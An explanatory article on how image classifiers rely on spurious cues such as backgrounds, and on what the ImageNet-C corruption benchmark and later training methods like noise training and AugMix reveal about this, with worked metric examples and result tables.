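# Spurious cues in image recognition and what corruption benchmarks reveal about them

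## The claim of 2018 and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cow" or "camel". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and a little noise, blur or fog that would not trouble a person can make them misclassify a picture. To measure this weakness, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) released two datasets with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs with such damage added, and Icons-50 is a set of icons for testing whether a network still recognises an object in a new drawing style. In one sentence of their introduction, dated July 2018, they wrote that future networks can overcome the challenges of both tests if the networks "do not rely on spurious correlations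 or cues inessential to the object's class".

The claim is hard to check because it joins two things that researchers measure differently. A score on damaged photographs is a count of a network's right and wrong answers. Finding out which features of the photographs led to those answers takes a separate experiment.

Hendrycks and Dietterich kept the phrase about inessential cues in the conference version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), but replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which tests whether a network's answer stays steady while an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Editing also garbled the sentence containing the phrase, so that future networks now appear to overcome "research" rather than "challenges". More importantly, the 2018 abstract described future networks that both learn the fundamental structure of a class and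 generalise robustly, while the 2019 abstract mentions only robust generalisation. The conference version therefore kept the phrase but dropped the part of the project that came closest to explaining it.

### Training sets and distribution shift

ImageNet, the source of the photographs in ImageNet-C, is a large collection of labelled images. Its standard version has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images in each. A classifier receives the pixel values of an image and computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. During training, an algorithm runs through the labelled images (the training set) and adjusts the network's internal weights so that its answers agree better with the labels. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, seeks the network \(f\) with the smallest average error:

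\[
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)
\]

Here \(x_i\) is an image, \(y_i\) its label, \(n\) the number of images, and \(\ell\) a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula does not take into account which part of the image the network uses, so a network that relies on the cow and one that relies on the grass receive the same penalty if they give the same answers.

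To see whether a network has learned anything beyond its training images, researchers test it on unseen images. Usually they shuffle a set of images and split it at random, so that both parts come from the same distribution, meaning that they contain the same kinds of scene in the same proportions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) objects that data do not come shuffled in nature. Its example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits collected from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST mixed the digits so that the training and test parts would contain similar writers. This discarded the information that would have shown which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

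A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it processes later. The later images might show fog, come from a new country, or be drawings instead of photographs. Such images are called out-of-distribution.

### The cow and the pasture

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) provides the field's stock example of a spurious cue. The paper reports the five most confident labels that a commercial tagging service returned for each of three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top labels were "cow", at a confidence of 0.99, "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third cow, also by the sea, they included "mammal" but not "cow". These results illustrate the suspicion that the service relied on backgrounds, but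 they prove little, because the photographs differ in more than their backgrounds and nobody outside the company knew what data the service had been trained on.

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the suspicion into a thought experiment. Suppose that most pictures of cows in a training set show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts. A network can then do well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on sand. Beery and colleagues ran their experiments on pictures from wildlife cameras fixed in place in the American Southwest. They trained on pictures from ten locations and tested on nine others to see how well recognition of the same species carries over to a new background. Later authors sometimes wrongly write as if Beery and colleagues had trained the cow-and-camel classifier.

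In this example, the cow's form, including its head, legs and outline, is a core feature because it belongs to the class itself. The pasture is an inessential cue, because a cow elsewhere is still a cow. Drawing style is also inessential, since a cow has the same label whether it is drawn in crayon or in flat vector graphics. The link between pasture and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation. It holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere, because pasture is not part of what makes the label correct. A cue is something in a picture, but a correlation is a property of a collection of pictures, so the same pasture would be useless for telling cows from camels in a collection where camels grazed on it just as often.

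An ordinary test will not catch the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 95 of every 100 cow pictures show grass and 95 of every 100 camel pictures show sand. A rule that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time on the training set, and about as often on a test set drawn at random from the same collection. On pictures of cows at the beach, it is always wrong. A rule based on the animal's shape would do better even on the training set, but training can still favour the ground. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives the usual explanation that standard training favours an attribute when it is closely correlated with the label and also easier to learn.

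Definitions of "spurious" vary, and Hendrycks and Dietterich offered none. In statistics, the word describes a correlation without causation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) distinguish core features, which are always part of the object's definition, from spurious features, which tend to appear alongside the object but are not part of it, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

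These tests can disagree, as an example from Bell and Wang (2024), *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, shows. The range of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, yet it is stable and could be useful for forecasting tides. Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that very few papers use a causal definition. More often, researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, will not generalise, is not what a person would use, or does social harm. The definition used above for the pasture combines irrelevance and failure to generalise. The 2018 sentence fits that definition well enough, though "inessential to the object's class" emphasises relevance.

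### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group cases like the cow under the term "shortcut", which they define as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It easily classified new images of the same kind. When stars and moons could also appear in each other's corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions rather than their shapes.

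At least three rules would have solved the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No test on images of the original kind can distinguish these rules. Varying the size of the objects would expose a network that counts pixels, but not one that uses position. An out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts that its shift disrupts, so a good score does not rule out others.

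Which shortcut a network learns depends on its architecture as well as the data. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer, which made position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, would have ruled out the position shortcut because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

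### Three readings of the sentence

In their 2018 sentence, Hendrycks and Dietterich predict only that a network that relies on no spurious correlations or inessential cues would pass the test, and they hedge the prediction with "can". A reader could easily mistake this for a diagnosis, that a network that passes the test relies on no such cues. Because the sentence introduces a pair of benchmarks, a reader could also mistake it for a recommendation that benchmarks should reward networks of this kind.

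The prediction is that a network free of spurious cues passes the test. The diagnosis is the converse, that a network which passes is free of such cues. Neither implies the other. If the prediction is true, a network that fails must be relying on some cue it should not use, but one that passes may still be relying on several. A high benchmark score is evidence that a network is free of spurious cues only if the diagnosis holds, at least roughly.

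There is a fair argument for the prediction. Geirhos and colleagues hold that a network copes with a shift only if the features it selected are still present afterwards, and that a little noise, harmless to human vision, can make a network fail when it interferes with a shortcut. Without the shortcut, the noise has less to interfere with. But noise and fog obscure the cow as well as the pasture, so a network that used no inessential cues and relied only on the cow's form might still fail if the image were corrupted enough.

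Evidence on this point has to come from networks whose cues researchers have examined independently of the benchmark. There is no complete list of inessential cues, so researchers cannot certify that a network uses none of them. They can, however, reduce a network's reliance on one cue, such as texture, and see whether its score on damaged images improves. If it does, they still have to rule out the possibility that the training method raised the score only by accustoming the network to strange-looking images.

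The diagnosis calls for the opposite procedure, which is to start with networks that score well and find out what they use. One can put the cow on a beach, or damage parts of the picture separately, as Singla and Feizi do. They took units from near the output of a trained network and showed paid workers the five images to which each unit responded most strongly, with the relevant area highlighted. The workers judged whether that area belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi then extended each judgement automatically to 65 images of the class, which gave them 52,521 images with core or spurious regions marked. A network that relies on core features should lose little accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, but much accuracy when it is added to the core regions. The method is more useful for cues found in a particular part of the picture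 than for drawing style, which affects the whole picture.

A single high-scoring network that still needs a pasture in the background to recognize a cow would refute the strict form of the diagnosis. A looser version, that networks with better scores tend to rely less on such cues, could still be true, and testing it requires comparing many networks on both measures. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Until someone has made the comparison, their rule puts the burden of proof on those who credit the network with the ability.

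The case for the recommendation would be stronger if networks with high scores also did better in settings the benchmark does not cover, and weaker if scores rose for reasons unrelated to cues. But experiments alone cannot settle the question, because it depends partly on why one objects to the cue. Someone who cares only about accuracy on farms may be content with a network that uses grass as a cue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that resembling humans is not always the goal either, since in medicine one may want a system that improves on human judgement. Hendrycks and Dietterich come closest to making a recommendation when they suggest that robustness to corruption may measure future progress in object recognition better than error on clean images, but their suggestion does not mention cues.

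Hendrycks and Dietterich assert the claim about cues without testing it directly. Their experiments compare the scores of different network designs and training methods, but none measures how much a network relies on a particular cue and compares that with its score on damaged images. They come closest in a short paragraph of the 2019 version, about a network trained partly on repainted photographs, which were meant to make it depend less on texture. They report that network's ImageNet-C score but do not check whether it did depend less on texture.

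## What ImageNet-C measures and which cues it can expose

A network's score on corrupted photographs can reveal different things about the cues it uses, depending on how the corruption changes each photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by using a computer program to apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, which are not used in training. The three noise types are Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of a picture taken in poor light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles; and impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels across the picture. The four blurs imitate a lens out of focus, a frosted window, a moving camera and a camera rushing towards the object. The four weather types are snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The four digital types are changes in contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic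 transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture.

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. They range from damage that hardly alters the picture to damage that can ruin it. Where possible, the program also varies the damage from image to image, so no two pictures have the same fog pattern. The types are not perfectly separate. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

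Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2018 rules let researchers train a network on ImageNet and any other images, but not on the 75 corruptions. People can recognise objects through unfamiliar distortions, such as a new Instagram filter, and the benchmark is meant to test networks for the same ability. A network trained on the test corruptions would get a misleadingly good score. The conference version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, only discourages such training and asks researchers to declare it. It allows other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with routine cropping and mirroring. For tuning, it supplies four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

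In one experiment, Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a network to give the same answer with and without uniform noise. Its score got worse at every setting they tried, and it did not improve even on the benchmark's own noise types. Being allowed to train on uniform noise therefore gave no advantage in this experiment, even though uniform noise is similar to the benchmark's Gaussian noise.

### From error rates to a score

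Let \(\bar{E}_c^{f}\) be the share of images that network \(f\) gets wrong under corruption \(c\), averaged over the five severities. The Corruption Error divides this figure by the same figure for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

\[
\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\bar{E}_c^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}
\]

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images when their brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

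A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any picture. To isolate the harm done by the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract the error on clean images, \(E_{\mathrm{clean}}\):

\[
\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\bar{E}_c^{f} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}
\]

The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

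Take ResNet-50, a 50-layer network of a design from 2015, on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 80 on this type, so its own average error is 0.80 × 88.6, or 70.9%. On clean images ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%. The relative Corruption Error is then

\[
\frac{70.9 - 23.9}{88.6 - 43.5} = \frac{47.0}{45.1} \approx 1.04,
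\]

or 104 as a percentage. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on noisy pictures than AlexNet does, but the noise costs it slightly more.

In both versions of the paper, the formulas use sums over the five severities instead of averages. The relative formula also lacks a pair of brackets, so it appears to subtract the clean error only once from the sum of five errors. That reading would give 83 for this example, but the paper's table has 104. *Larger is not Better*, a survey of the field by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), includes the brackets.

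Relative Corruption Error divides a network's increase in error by AlexNet's, so a modest increase looks large where AlexNet's own increase is small. JPEG compression, for example, raises AlexNet's error by only 17.2 percentage points. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative Corruption Error of 229 on JPEG compression, which raises its average across all corruption types (relative mCE) from about 110 to 117.9.

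### The results of 2018 and 2019

The table lists the networks roughly from oldest design to newest. All were trained only on clean ImageNet images. "BN" stands for batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
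| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy in general, and that from AlexNet to ResNet "robustness in itself has barely changed".

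The reason is easier to see in plain error rates, calculated by multiplying the published Corruption Errors by AlexNet's published errors. Averaged over the 15 types, AlexNet's error rises 35.4 points, from 43.5% on clean images to 78.9% on corrupted ones. ResNet-50's rises 37.1 points, from 23.9% to about 61.0%. ResNet-50 is about 18 points better on corrupted images, but it was already almost 20 points better on clean ones.

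However, the conclusion that robustness "barely changed" depends on measuring it by the percentage points of accuracy lost. AlexNet has fewer correct answers to lose. Its accuracy drops from 56.5% to 21.1%, so it keeps about 37% of its correct answers, while ResNet-50 drops from 76.1% to 39.0% and keeps about 51%. Both calculations are valid, but measured by the share of correct answers kept, robustness had improved considerably.

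The larger networks did better on both measures. DenseNets, which feed the output of each layer to many later layers, and ResNeXts, which process an image along parallel branches, have relative mCEs well below 100. Accuracy on clean images does not explain this, since DenseNet-121 does worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50 beats ResNet-50 by only one point on clean images but by 8.5 points of mCE. Within each design, the bigger version did better still, and ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2. Shrinking a network made it do worse. A small CondenseNet, which is a slimmed-down relative of DenseNet, had an mCE of 80.8, and a smaller one had 84.6. Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that extra capacity makes a network more stable, and expected even larger networks to improve further.

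All the networks in this comparison learned from the same photographs, which contained the same spurious correlations. Given the scores, ResNeXt-101 could have made better use of the animals' forms than ResNet-50 did, or it could have used the same mixture of forms and backgrounds but extracted it more reliably from damaged pictures.

These figures are out of date. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, MViTv2-L, a network trained only on the standard ImageNet images, has an mCE of 41.9 and a relative mCE of 53.5. BEiTv2-L, which was first trained on a larger ImageNet collection, scores 28.6 and 29.7. The finding that robustness had not improved therefore does not hold for newer networks, though some of the later gains come from training on altered images, and models trained on web images may have learned from similarly corrupted ones.

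The expectation that larger networks would do better has held up less well. Wang and colleagues found that going beyond 100 million adjustable weights brought little benefit for the added size. MaxViT-L has almost twice as many weights as MaxViT-B, but its mCE is only half a point lower. Their table also contains a large exception. Among ViT networks trained first on the larger ImageNet collection, increasing the number of weights from 87 million to 304 million cut the mCE from 61.8 to 39.7.

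### How varied the 15 types are

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected a better score to mean that a model was more robust in general, because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. They had some evidence that variety matters, since a benchmark of noise alone would have missed the harm done by a denoising program they tested. When they ran the program on images before classification, the mCE of ResNet-50 worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. Their explanation was that the program slightly smoothed every picture, so any gain on noise was lost on other corruptions.

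The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C may not be 15 independent tests. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. It also points out that there was no objective criterion for deciding whether a benchmark covers a wide range of independent corruptions. The three noise types in ImageNet-C look like a case of overlap. ResNet-50 has Corruption Errors of 80, 82 and 83 on them, and ResNet-18 has 87, 88 and 91. Every type has the same weight in the average, so a method that helps only against noise can improve three of the 15 scores.

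More varied corruptions would make the ImageNet-C score a better measure of how networks handle damaged images in general, but they would not by themselves show whether networks rely on spurious cues, because none of these corruptions changes what is in the scene.

### Objects in their usual places

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each validation photograph. If the original shows a cow on a pasture, so does every copy. In some copies the grass is hard to make out, but no corruption replaces it with sand or water. Because every photograph has the same number of copies, the correlation between pasture and the label "cow" is exactly as strong in ImageNet-C as in the clean validation set. A network that uses the pasture to recognize cows can keep doing so as long as it can detect the grass.

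ImageNet-P, the companion test of 2019, has the same limitation and also ignores whether the network's predictions are correct. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph slowly tilts, slides, brightens or changes in one of seven other ways. The score is based on how often the network's prediction changes between frames, again relative to AlexNet. ResNet-18, for example, changes its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the scale of the picture changes. A network that labelled every frame of an empty pasture "cow" would get a perfect score on that sequence. In practice, a more stable network can also be less accurate under corruption. VGG-19 is more stable than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-P but has a worse mCE on ImageNet-C.

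### A worked example with two cues

An invented example shows what can happen when the spurious correlation is left in place. Suppose that a classifier must choose between two equally common labels, \(y = +1\) and \(y = -1\), using two measurements, a core cue and a spurious cue. The core cue equals \(y\) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious cue equals \(y\) plus independent noise with the same distribution. The core cue is like a blurry impression of the animal's form, and the spurious cue is like an equally blurry impression of the ground beneath it.

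One rule uses the core cue alone and answers +1 if the measurement is positive. Another adds the two cues and answers +1 if the sum is positive. If the noise has standard deviation \(\sigma_c\) on the core cue and \(\sigma_s\) on the spurious cue, their accuracies are

\[
\text{core alone: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_c}\right), \qquad
\text{sum: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2}}\right),
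\]

where \(\Phi(z)\) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below \(z\). Adding the cues doubles the signal, but independent noises partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only from 1 to about 1.41. The sum is therefore right 92.1% of the time and the core cue alone 84.1%. No other rule based on these two cues does better than the sum, so standard training with enough data would lead to it.

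| Change to the cues | Core cue alone | Sum of both cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Noise doubled on both | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Noise doubled on the core cue only | 69.1% | 81.4% |
| Noise doubled on the spurious cue only | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| Spurious cue reversed, original noise | 84.1% | 50.0% |

Doubling the noise on both cues is the simplest model of a corruption that covers the whole picture. Both rules get worse, but the one that uses the spurious cue stays ahead. If only the core cue is damaged, the spurious rule's lead grows from 8 points to about 12, since the ground still indicates the answer when the animal is hard to see. The core rule does better only when the spurious cue is damaged more than the core cue. From the two formulas, \(\sigma_s\) must exceed \(\sqrt{3}\), or about 1.73, times \(\sigma_c\), and doubling the noise on the spurious cue alone is just enough.

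In the last row the spurious cue equals \(-y\) plus noise, as if the cows had moved to the desert and the camels to the pasture. The two cues cancel out, so their sum does no better than chance. This failure makes spurious correlations dangerous, and noise, blur and fog cannot reproduce it. A corruption test penalises reliance on a cue only if the corruption damages that cue, and even then the penalty can be smaller than the advantage the cue still brings.

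The relative measure does not solve the problem. If the core rule is the baseline, in the role of AlexNet, and the noise on both cues doubles, the sum of the cues has a Corruption Error of about 78 and a relative Corruption Error of about 107. These numbers are close to ResNet-50's averages of 76.7 and 105.0, but only by accident, and they are no evidence that ResNet-50 differed from AlexNet in this way. The example does show that a network could get a lower mCE and a slightly higher relative mCE merely by adding a spurious cue to the core one.

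Real networks are more complicated than a sum of two numbers. Their cues are seldom independent, and a network may give a cue more weight in some pictures than in others, which could make matters worse. When fog hides the cow, the pasture is the best remaining clue, so a network that ignored the ground in clear pictures might start to use it in damaged ones and score higher.

The example shows that two of the readings of the 2018 sentence cannot hold as general laws. The prediction was that a network free of spurious cues would pass the test, but the core rule scores lower when both cues are damaged. The diagnosis was that a network that passes is free of spurious cues, but the higher-scoring rule uses one. Either reading might still be roughly right for the cues and corruptions that occur in photographs.

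### Cues that the damage does reach

The benchmark should be most informative about inessential cues that its corruptions damage more than they damage the object's shape. Fine surface texture is the clearest example, because noise, blur and pixelation can erase the pattern of an animal's coat while leaving its outline visible. The benchmark should be less informative about a background cue such as a pasture, because much of a broad green area survives these corruptions. None of the 15 corruption types moves an object within the frame or turns a photograph into a drawing, so the benchmark can reveal little about reliance on position or drawing style.

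The scores for separate corruption types are slightly more informative than the average. ResNet-50's relative Corruption Error is 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 126 for frosted-glass blur, 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic transformation. It loses less accuracy than AlexNet under changes of light and more under some disturbances of local detail. This is only weak evidence that ResNet-50 relies more heavily on fine texture, because defocus blur also removes fine detail, and there ResNet-50 scores 97, slightly better than AlexNet. The high scores for JPEG compression and elastic transformation are also partly due to AlexNet's small losses on those types.

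ImageNet-C corrupts the whole image, so a loss of accuracy on it cannot be assigned to one cue. Researchers can get a clearer answer by corrupting only one part of the image, as Singla and Feizi did with noise. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) states the premise of such experiments, which is that the accuracy a network loses when some information is corrupted is a proxy for how important that information was to the network. A filtering step kept the corruption of spurious features away from the core regions.

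When an image is damaged to disrupt a particular cue, a small loss of accuracy can mean that the network does not need the cue, or that it can still detect the cue despite the damage. In one test in *Spuriosity Rankings*, which rotated patches of the image, a vision transformer often lost almost no accuracy where a ResNet lost more. The most likely reason, according to the paper, is that vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, are generally resistant to rearranged patches. A good score on ImageNet-C is ambiguous in the same way.

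Another approach is to show the cue without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a collection of real photographs that contain a spurious feature of an ImageNet class but no example of the class. A network that does not rely on the feature should give that class a low probability. All the tested networks that were trained only on the standard ImageNet images were heavily influenced by such features, and the researchers traced the problem mainly to the training set rather than the network's design. If they are right, there is little reason to expect that switching from a ResNet to a ResNeXt would remove the problem if the training photographs stayed the same.

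Training can make a network more robust to corruption while making it rely more on spurious cues. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead it. Wang and colleagues report that it can also improve robustness to ordinary corruptions. *Corner Cases* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that it also increases reliance on spurious features when the changes are too small to break the spurious correlation. The two-cue example suggests why this can happen. If the noise on the core cue doubles during training while the spurious cue is unchanged, the most accurate rule gives the spurious cue four times the weight of the core one.

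## Training on distorted images and the rise in ImageNet-C scores

In the years after 2018, researchers brought ResNet-50's mCE down from 76.7 to the sixties, mostly by training it on altered copies of the ImageNet photographs. The networks may have stopped relying on an inessential cue that the corruptions damage, such as fine texture. In that case, the gains should appear wherever a corruption damages that cue, whatever the corruption looks like. Alternatively, the networks may have improved only because the training distortions resemble those in the test, and the gains should then shrink on distortions unlike those used in training.

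### Networks that practised on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had people and networks sort the same degraded pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise to prevent a longer look. Across 82,880 trials and 12 kinds of distortion, people did better than three standard networks on nearly every kind. Under strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" almost regardless of the picture.

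The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 network from scratch on each distortion. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it was trained on, but did badly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. Training on more image types hardly helped. Networks trained to high accuracy on eight image types, with one of the two noises held out, scored 11 to 14% on the missing noise, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained only on that noise.

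The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A network that had learned to find a dog's outline through one should have found some of it through the other. The failure suggests that the specialist networks had adapted to the statistics of one particular noise. However, the test was harsh. The pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had their contrast cut to 30%, and later researchers who got better results used much weaker noise.

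### Low and high spatial frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tried to explain why training on noisy images helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and capture gradual changes, such as the shift from a bright sky to a darker field. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and capture fine detail, such as hair, blades of grass and sharp edges. In natural photographs, most of the strength is in the low frequencies.

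Yin and colleagues identified the frequencies that a corruption affects by subtracting the original picture from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur mainly changes the high frequencies, but it removes detail instead of adding it. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect the low frequencies.

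Suppose a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore high frequencies. Noise and blur then affect little of the information it uses. But the network has to rely more on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes alter, so it would do better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast.

The researchers checked the idea by adding one striped pattern at a time to the test images:

\[
\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}
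\]

Here \(X\) is the image, \(U_{i,j}\) a pattern with one frequency and direction, \(v\) its strength and \(r\) a random sign. Plotting the error for every pattern gives a map of the network's sensitivity to each frequency. The network with standard training was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained with Gaussian noise was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest.

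The results on ImageNet-C fit this account fairly well. The table gives accuracy for three ResNet-50 networks. The last was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm selected for accuracy on clean pictures. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes both.

| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
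|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruption types | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by 6.5 points, but nearly all of that came from the three noise types. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 68.5% on those three and only from 53.5% to 53.7% on the other nine, because the gains on blur and compression barely outweighed the losses on fog, contrast and brightness. Someone who looked only at the average would think the network had become more robust in general.

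The frequency account makes practice and cue-dropping compatible, because practising on noise can lead a network to stop using fine detail. It is less clear whether fine detail is an inessential cue. Yin and colleagues also trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the high frequencies. The networks classified more than half of the pictures correctly, using features that people could barely see. When only low frequencies were kept, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%. Networks can therefore use information that people do not. But the high frequencies include the edges of a cow's outline as well as the texture of its coat, so a network that ignores them also loses part of a core feature.

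The account also fails for fog. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", a random pattern whose strength at each frequency matches that of the benchmark's fog, and trained a network on it. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training on fog noise should have helped with fog, but accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that photographs hold so much of their information in low frequencies that a network cannot easily learn to ignore those frequencies.

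Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's sensitivity to particular frequencies depends on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. They also added a term to the training objective that shifts this sensitivity, and accuracy on robustness tests improved.

### AugMix and noise training

AutoAugment's results suggested that varied distortions work better than a single one. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) built on that idea. It makes three altered versions of each training picture, each by applying one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the three with random weights, and blends the result with the original. The blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can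 make it unrecognisable.

The method also penalises the network for changing its mind. For each picture it makes two mixed versions and adds a second term to the usual penalty for a wrong answer:

\[
\mathcal{L}(p_{\mathrm{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\mathrm{orig}};\, p_{\mathrm{mix1}};\, p_{\mathrm{mix2}})
\]

Each \(p\) is the set of probabilities the network gives to the classes for one version of the picture, and \(y\) is the correct label. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the three sets agree and grows as they differ, and \(\lambda\) sets its weight. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, random operations alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the blending cut it to 13.1%, and then adding the consistency penalty cut it further to 11.2%.

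AugMix gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 68.4 on ImageNet-C, compared with 80.6 for the researchers' own baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported a better baseline of 76.7 for the same design, so the improvement is 12 points or 8, depending on which baseline is used. Error fell on all 15 corruption types and also on clean images, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Combining AugMix with training on stylised images, which are photographs given the textures of paintings, lowered the mCE to 64.9.

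To keep the test corruptions out of training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and used no noise or blur. They also mention the hypothesis that networks fail because they rely on spurious correlations in the high frequencies. Using the striped-pattern test on CIFAR-10, they found that AugMix made a network much more robust at middle and high frequencies. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the test measures how easily an added pattern disrupts a network, and a pattern can do that even if the network never used anything like it to recognise an object.

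Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, returned to plain noise and got much better results with it than earlier attempts had. They took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further on batches in which half the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise. The strength of the noise was crucial. They chose it from nine values inspired by the noise in ImageNet-C, and they attributed the 2018 networks' failure to generalise partly to the far stronger noise used to train those networks.

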